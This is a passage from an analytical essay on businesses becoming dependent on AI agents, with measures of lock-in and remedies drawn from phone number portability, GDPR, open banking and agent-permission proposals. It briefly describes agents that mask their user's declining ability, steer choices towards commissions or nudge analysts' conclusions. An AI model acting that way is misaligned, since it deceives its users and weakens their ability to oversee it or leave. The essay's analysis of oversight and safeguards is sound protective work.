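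In principle, the owner could apply this to the share of orders she chooses herself. She normally goes back to her old habits after a busy fortnight of letting the system choose everything. If she returns to them more slowly each time, she may be close to giving them up for good. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest, as a direction for research, that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect gradual disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects.

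The method will probably fail here because it assumes that conditions change slowly and that the system has a normal state it returns to. But many handovers are single decisions. For example, Anthropic chose the date when new Claude Code sessions began starting in auto mode, and data on users' earlier habits would not have revealed it. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, nothing pulls the leader's advantage back towards a normal level, so there is no recovery to slow down before lock-in.

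Dependence may not have a tipping point. In the worked example, the exit cost just grows a little faster with each step. There are also likely to be too few data points. A year of weekly figures gives 52, and with that many, an estimate of *a* near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.24 either way. By the time the owner had collected enough data to see a trend, she would probably be using a different version of the system. A capable agent could also make the shop's results steadier while she became less able to run it, so the variance would fall when the warning sign is a rise.

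A timed trial avoids most of these problems because it creates a disturbance on purpose and measures the recovery directly, instead of inferring it from small fluctuations.

### What would have warned people on platforms

The platform histories allow a rough test, in hindsight, of whether each measure would have changed before YouTube removed small channels from its ad programme, Facebook reduced the reach of publishers' posts, or Amazon's share of sales grew large.

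| Measure | What it would have shown | Early warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Take rate | Amazon's average was still 19% in 2014, eight years after it began storing and shipping sellers' goods | No |
| Number of options | Creators and sellers could always use other sites | No |
| Approvals and refusals | Creators made every decision about their own videos | No |
| Share of audience or sales that would survive leaving | LittleThings had built its audience on Facebook, while The Guardian had many direct readers | Yes |
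| Priced exit cost | Sellers could not take reviews or search rankings elsewhere, and creators could not take subscribers | Yes |
| A trial of doing without | A publisher that stopped posting for a week could have counted its remaining visitors | Probably |

The measures of dependence work best. Counting options works badly because creators could always move to another site, even though few customers would have followed. Heitzig and Potham's measure might have worked better if its list of goals had included "reach 10,000 viewers" as well as "publish a video", since the chance of reaching that many viewers elsewhere presumably fell as viewers gathered on YouTube. But a creator would have needed data about audiences on other sites to estimate that chance.

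Podcasters can easily switch apps, so a measure of how hard it is to leave would correctly have given no alarm. Small YouTube channels could also leave easily, but they still lost their payments in 2018. The measure would have missed that change, although most of the channels had little money at stake.

These warnings would have shown only that a platform could worsen its terms, not whether or when it would. Amazon's sellers would have had the warning from about 2006, and a seller who responded by refusing to use Amazon's warehouses might have given up many years of good sales. Nobody has counted how many businesses had equally high exit costs on platforms that kept treating them well, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

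### A small set for one organisation

A firm that uses agents could follow five figures without needing anything from the AI company:

| Measure | How often | What should cause concern | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Ten a month | The share falls for two months running | Chance, or harder errors |
| Own choice recorded before seeing the agent's | Twenty decisions a quarter | Reviewers nearly always drop their choice and can't explain why | The agent's choices really are better |
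| Exit cost, in months of benefit | Twice a year | It rises although the list of tasks is the same | A one-off event, such as a half-finished software change |
| Tasks with an alternative used that quarter | Quarterly | The share falls without anyone having decided on it | The firm chose one supplier to get a discount |
| Timed work without AI | Twice a year | It takes longer each time and doesn't recover within days | New staff or a busy week |

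The planted-error test will produce the most false alarms. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average will catch five or fewer out of ten in about 15% of months, or roughly twice a year, so a single bad month is not worth acting on. Two bad months in a row should happen by chance only about once in 44 pairs of consecutive months.

The firm should worry most when supervision and dependence both get worse while bills and satisfaction stay the same. Suppose that over a year the share of planted errors caught falls from 70% to 40% and the exit cost rises from three months of benefit to nine, but everyone is still happy with the system. The firm is becoming less able to notice a reason to leave as leaving becomes more expensive. Either change alone is less serious, because a firm with careless reviewers can still leave once it discovers a problem if switching is easy, and a locked-in firm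 that checks carefully will at least know when the service declines and can complain, negotiate or prepare to move.

Falling approvals are a poor reason for alarm. A rise in the number of tasks that agents handle is also a poor reason if the firm can still do those tasks another way.

The figures will become less reliable if managers turn them into targets. A manager whose bonus depends on a low exit cost has a reason to accept an optimistic quote, and reviewers whose jobs depend on catching planted errors may look for little else. Someone outside the team should therefore plant the errors and obtain the quotes.

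A single firm also can't see whether its alternative, such as a wholesaler's phone line, is about to close because other customers have stopped using it. Detecting that would require comparable figures from many organisations. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set a minimum standard for what AI companies report about their own use of agents, but no similar standard would cover the shops.

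## Ways to slow or reverse the transfer, and how they have worked

The owner of the bicycle shop could learn from these measures that she is becoming dependent, but knowing that doesn't help her leave. Governments have tried since the 1990s to make older intermediaries easier to leave, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Keeping a phone number

People who changed mobile phone companies once had to take a new number and tell everyone who might call them. Number portability removes that one obstacle to leaving by letting customers keep their old number. Singapore introduced it in full in 1997, and many countries followed.

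Phone number portability began in the United States in November 2003. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, studied phone plans from January 2003 to June 2004 and found that average fees fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a 24-month contract. Companies with larger market shares cut their prices more. Portability took effect in all the major US markets at once, so the researchers could not compare them with similar markets that lacked it, and some of the fall might have happened anyway.

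European data support the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013) used data on 47 companies in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. They estimate that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% and was worth about €880 million a quarter to consumers.

*Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries and found that the rule lowered prices only where companies had to move a number within five days. Even there, the effect took about a year to appear. In the UK, moving a number took 25 days on average at first, and only 12% of residential customers who changed company kept theirs. Once the average fell to five days, about 18% did, along with 80% of businesses that switched. Most residential customers who switched still took a new number, so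 a measure can lower prices without everyone using it.

Number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they switch carriers, helped heavy users most. According to *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, US prices fell by $0.50 a month on the smallest plans and by $8 on the largest. *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that prices for toll-free business numbers also fell more on larger contracts. This fits the idea that people who use an intermediary more have more to lose by leaving it.

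Some customers had also been putting up with poor service to keep their numbers. AT&T, which had the lowest service quality in the data Chen and colleagues used, lost 4.2 percentage points of market share after portability began. Verizon, which had the highest, gained 1.3 points. Both had cut prices by nearly 6%, so price alone doesn't explain the difference.

Market shares can also stay fairly steady while many people switch, so stable shares are weak evidence that people can't leave. *Number portability statistics for the fourth quarter of 2025*, from the Polish telecoms regulator UKE, reports that customers moved about 1.7 million mobile numbers in 2025. Orange's net gain from these moves was only 27,205 users. Romania's regulator, ANCOM (2026), counted about 1.5 million moves in the same year.

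### Data exports with nowhere to go

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, tried to reduce a different obstacle to leaving a service, the loss of stored personal data. It gives people a right to take their data from one service to another. In the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019), a survey of 27,524 people, half had heard of this right and 13% said they had used it. The 13% figure seems high, because *Two years of GDPR* (2020), from the regulation research centre CERRE, reported little sign that people were using the right. Some of those surveyed may have been thinking of moving a phone number or a bank account.

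Companies often failed to provide the data properly. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (2024), Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags requested data from 129 online services each year from 2020 to 2022. They counted a response as compliant if it arrived within a month, was in a suitable format, and included everything the user had knowingly supplied. Only 16% of the services complied in all three years.

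Even a complete file was often useless because many services could not import it. In the researchers' earlier study, about 77% of services offered no way to import data from elsewhere, and the later study found no real improvement. A phone number is a single item that works on any network, but someone leaving a music or shopping service may receive a folder of files that no rival can read. Small services had the most to gain from bringing in competitors' customers, but they did less to support data transfers than popular services did. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that small services saw the law more as a burden than an opportunity. The study did not measure prices or market shares, but a right that worked so poorly probably did not change them much.

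The GDPR as a whole also had drawbacks. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and estimates that the law reduced weekly visits by about 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most. These losses can't be blamed on portability alone, but they show that a law meant to give people more control can leave them with fewer alternatives to the largest companies.

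### Banks, browsers and messages

Open banking lets customers use a new service without closing their old account. In 2017 the UK's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to let other companies read a customer's account data and start payments, if the customer agreed. A budgeting app could then work with an account at any of these banks. By 2024 about 10 million people and small businesses were using open banking. Open banking made it easier to use several providers, but many users kept the same main account. The number of users therefore doesn't measure how much market shares or prices changed.

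Choice screens deal with defaults by having people who set up a phone pick a browser or search engine from a list, instead of getting whichever one the manufacturer installed. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has required the largest platforms to show these screens since March 2024. Several small browser makers soon reported many more installations, but they started from a low base, and Safari and Chrome remained far ahead. Many people may prefer these two browsers, or may pick the name they know.

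A choice screen can also fail without users noticing, because people who never see it have no reason to complain that it is missing. Under an earlier EU settlement, Microsoft had to offer Windows users a choice of browsers. It failed to show the screen to about 15 million people between May 2011 and July 2012, and the European Commission fined it €561 million.

Interoperability lets users of competing services deal with one another, which makes it easier to switch services without losing contact with other people. The DMA requires WhatsApp to let rival messaging services connect to it. In late 2025, WhatsApp began opening chats in Europe to two small services, BirdyChat and Haiku. Signal and Threema had said they didn't plan to connect, because they feared weakening their users' privacy. An obligation on the largest company therefore helps only if rivals want to connect, and it is too early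 to expect a change in market shares.

### Moving an agent's memory

An AI agent is harder to move than a phone number because much of what it stores is conclusions about its user. Syrmoudis and colleagues distinguish data that users supply from data that a service observes or infers. Suppose the shop's owner has given her agent a list of suppliers, and the agent has recorded 600 orders and inferred that she will pay extra for fast delivery in spring but not in winter. EU guidance on the GDPR treats the list and the order records as portable, but not the agent's conclusion about delivery, which may be what a new agent would take longest to learn.

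Permissions, standing instructions and unfinished jobs would have to move too. Tomašev and colleagues propose a standard format for saving partly completed work, so that another agent could finish it. If the shop's agent had ordered half the parts for a repair, its replacement could look up which ones.

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Portability Revisited* that people should keep their data in a secure space of their own and let apps and agents use it there, rather than having to ask companies for copies. To change agents, a user would withdraw one company's access and give it to another. One of the four authors, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, a company with an interest in this approach. The proposal would remove much of the work of moving records, but somebody would still have to run the storage, and that operator could become another intermediary that is hard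 to leave.

The owner may also have good reasons not to move everything. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) describes a study that looked at social media profiles and concluded that portability is empowering only if it suits the context. The owner may want a new agent to know her suppliers but not what she told the old one about her divorce. Taking a copy also doesn't delete the original, so she would have to request deletion separately.

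Portability is likely to increase delegation. In the earlier worked example, halving the exit cost at every step would lead a careful owner to hand over three tasks instead of two, but her total over the two periods would rise from 8 to 16.5. A short-sighted owner who handed over all five tasks would end up 12.5 ahead instead of 25 behind.

### An agent that owes loyalty to its user

Making it easier to leave doesn't help a user who never notices that her agent is serving someone else. The law already deals with this problem for human agents. A lawyer or broker generally has to put the client's interests first and may not take secret payments from the other side. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties.

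Such a duty would forbid a shopping agent to choose the more expensive of two equally good toasters to earn a commission. It would also cover cases that a portability law misses, such as an agent that hides a cheaper rival. But a company that earns its money from sellers would struggle to reconcile the duty with its business. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a similar objection to Balkin's idea in 2019, pointing out that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders.

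Enforcement would be difficult too. A shopper can't tell from one purchase whether a commission influenced it, and she is unlikely to sue over a few pounds. But a regulator could run thousands of test purchases, vary the commissions and see whether the agent's choices changed, much as the researchers did in the mock online store.

Loyalty also can't make an agent competent. An agent that sincerely tries to help may still accept the first offer it receives. And an owner who can't do without her agent may be just as dependent on a loyal one, although it would be less likely to exploit her.

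### Permissions that run out

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026, proposes limits on how much authority an agent holds and for how long. An agent could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. It would get access for risky tasks only when needed and for as long as the task lasted, sometimes after a person had approved it. The system would automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if the agent's behaviour became suspicious.

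The limits would also apply when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop's agent may spend up to £200 on brake pads and asks a second agent to compare delivery times. The second agent would receive the shop's postcode but no right to spend money. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, doesn't support restrictions this fine. It gives access to a whole tool or none of it.

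These proposals are mainly about security, but the same method could slow a gradual transfer of control if standing permissions expired on a fixed date unless the user renewed them. Under most settings, a step continues until someone reverses it, so a busy owner who does nothing keeps the arrangement. When a permission expired, the agent could go back to asking for approval, which is safer than abruptly leaving the shop without parts.

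Renewal could also help with the weakest condition in the test for a cumulative transfer, that nobody ever offers the delegator the final arrangement as a whole. Once a year, the owner could review everything the agent now does, what it costs and how long the shop would need to replace it, then decide whether to continue. By then, she may renew only because leaving has become hard. An earlier first renewal, perhaps after three months, would let her decide while she could still leave easily.

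The number of requests has to stay small. Five permissions that each expire every three months would produce 20 requests a year, whereas some of Anthropic's testers faced more than 50 in a single session. But people may approve even 20 without reading them, and no published trial has tested whether expiring permissions change how much people delegate.

### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

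Tomašev and colleagues also want users to decide how to check a task before delegating it. If nobody could verify the result, the system would divide the task into parts small enough to verify. The user might inspect a part herself or pay an independent auditor, and software could test code or prove mathematically that a calculation was correct. Several agents could also judge the result, with payment going to those who agreed with the majority. A third party would hold the working agent's fee until the work passed.

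Dividing a task into parts that can be checked suits software much better than matters of judgment. A test can show whether a booking page accepts a deposit, but not which of two good suppliers the owner should prefer. It also doesn't prevent the kind of influence that Claude Code had on the data analysts. Each of their methods was defensible, so every part could have passed a check while the agent still influenced the conclusion.

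Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. If the owner's agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, she can't reasonably check what the third one does. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. A permanent record would show who had delegated what. In practice a company would have to accept liability for the agent, since software can't pay compensation.

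Liability addresses a problem that portability and price promises leave open. The owner in the earlier example put up with a faulty update because leaving would have cost her more. If the provider had to pay for the wrong parts, she would recover her loss, and the provider would have a strong reason to fix the fault. However, companies might avoid liability by having a user approve everything. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for decisions they couldn't really control.

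They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests, many of them false alarms, will start to approve by habit. They propose letting routine work proceed and making approval more demanding when the stakes are high or something unexpected happens, for example by requiring the reviewer to give a reason. This is sensible, but something has to decide which cases are uncertain. The paper notes that AI models can be overconfident when they are wrong, so a confident mistake might pass without extra scrutiny. The paper proposes a framework and sample message formats but does not test them on users.

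### Keeping some work in human hands

An organisation can also decide never to delegate all of a task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. For junior staff, the system would choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability and gradually withdraw its help. This could preserve the way beginners become experts, which a company loses if agents do all the simple work.

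The bicycle shop owner might protect herself at low cost by doing a tenth of her orders by hand. This would take about £20 worth of her time a month, as long as the whole job still took only £200 worth. In the earlier example, an intermediary without rivals could charge her up to £400 a month more once she had forgotten how to order parts. Nobody knows whether a tenth of the orders is enough practice to keep the skill.

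Working without AI does more harm where AI does the job better. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma by 8 percentage points, a hospital that works without it on one day in twenty will find adenomas in about four fewer patients per thousand. The hospital could avoid much of this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or record their own findings before they see the AI's.

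Practising without the system also keeps alternatives usable. A shop that places real orders by phone every few months will find out before an emergency if a supplier has closed its phone line or if only one employee knows the account number. Such a trial slows work for a few afternoons, but the shop can schedule it for a quiet week.

### European and American rules in late 2026

No single EU law covers everything that might keep someone with an AI agent, but several cover parts of it:

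| Law | What it does for someone who wants to switch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Lets people obtain and move personal data | Much of what an agent has inferred about them |
| Digital Markets Act | Requires designated large platforms to offer continuous data transfers and some choice screens | Companies and services that the Commission has not designated |
| Data Act | Gives users access to data from connected devices and makes it easier to change cloud provider | The skills and habits tied to one system |
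| AI Act | Sets human oversight rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Most everyday shopping and office agents |

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could matter most to businesses. From January 2027, it will bar cloud providers from charging customers for switching. A firm whose agent runs on a cloud service could then move its data more cheaply, though it would still have to rebuild any connections that work only with its old provider.

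The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, so the Commission could use it to regulate AI agents. But the Commission must first designate a particular company's assistant, normally because the assistant is already very large. The law is therefore better suited to restraining an established intermediary than to addressing dependence early.

Fenwick and colleagues argue that European rules still favour the companies that hold data, because a person's control depends on what those companies provide. A right to request a file gives a person much less control than being able to work with the data directly.

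The United States has no general federal right to move personal data, though California's privacy law includes one. US regulators can also impose narrow switching rules nationwide, as they did with phone number portability. Existing competition law may also give shopping agents more reason to search beyond Amazon. If the FTC wins its case over Amazon's pricing rules, sellers could find it easier to offer lower prices elsewhere. Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that an AI agent must be loyal to its user, or that a permission to act must expire.

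### What slowing down can cost

Human approval can make people less safe when it replaces a better automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring human approval instead of the AI check would have let through almost 800 more dangerous commands. Requiring both would have added very little safety and would have interrupted people all day. Human review is more valuable for plans, purchases that are hard to reverse, and decisions about what the user wants.

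A cautious firm can also lose customers. Suppose two companies sell repair software, and one has a person study every major change its agents propose. If this adds a week to each release and customers can't see the benefit, they may choose the faster company. The careful one then has to drop the review or shrink. For this situation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors," which are checks that every provider must carry out for certain tasks, such as payments or handling health data. They also want a minimum level of reliability for all users, since otherwise only wealthier customers might be able to afford careful verification.

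A floor works only where the rule applies. If one country requires expensive checks and its neighbours don't, some of the work may move there. Rules can also protect large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Portability is easier to defend against these objections because it lets people keep the benefits of delegation. But every phone company had to pay for the systems that moved numbers, and Lyons notes that companies may pass such costs on to customers.

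### What one user can do, and what takes agreement

The measures interrupt different parts of the process, and some are within a single user's reach:

| Measure | What it would interrupt | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Portable data, memory and settings | Exit costs that grow with each step | Governments or an industry group, so that rivals can import them |
| Interoperability | The loss of contact with people who stay | Governments and competing companies |
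| Choice screens | Defaults that people never reconsider | Governments |
| A duty of loyalty | Choices that favour whoever pays the intermediary | Governments, or large customers through contracts |
| Expiring permissions | Handovers that continue because nobody reviews them | One user, with a calendar reminder if the agent has no such setting |
| Liability for mistakes | Losses that a user tolerates because leaving costs more | Governments, or large customers through contracts |
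| Some work done by hand | Loss of skill and of the means to judge the agent | One user or firm |
| Practice without the system | Alternatives that no longer work | One user or firm |

The shop's owner could start with the last two measures and set a reminder to review her agent's permissions every three months. She could also keep her own copy of her supplier list and order history in a spreadsheet. These steps don't require a new law or the AI company's help, and they would protect her even if the company went bankrupt.

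A large customer, such as a hospital group, could refuse to buy a system unless the contract fixed future prices, required the provider to export the group's records in a usable form and made the provider pay for certain mistakes. The group has the most bargaining power before it signs. A small shop usually has to accept standard terms, but a trade association could negotiate for hundreds of shops if competition law allowed it.

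If most shops stop using a wholesaler's phone line, one careful owner can't keep it open, just as Ithaca's remaining passengers couldn't save their railway. Keeping the phone line would take an agreement among enough customers to cover its cost.

Such agreements may work better if they are made early. Arthur's model suggests that a small early push can change which technology wins, but may do little after most people have adopted one. AI still drives only a small share of online sales, so retailers and AI companies could adopt a common format for an agent's memory and permissions before many shoppers depend on one company's version. The companies with the most users have the least reason to agree to a common format, and their reluctance will probably grow as they gain more users.
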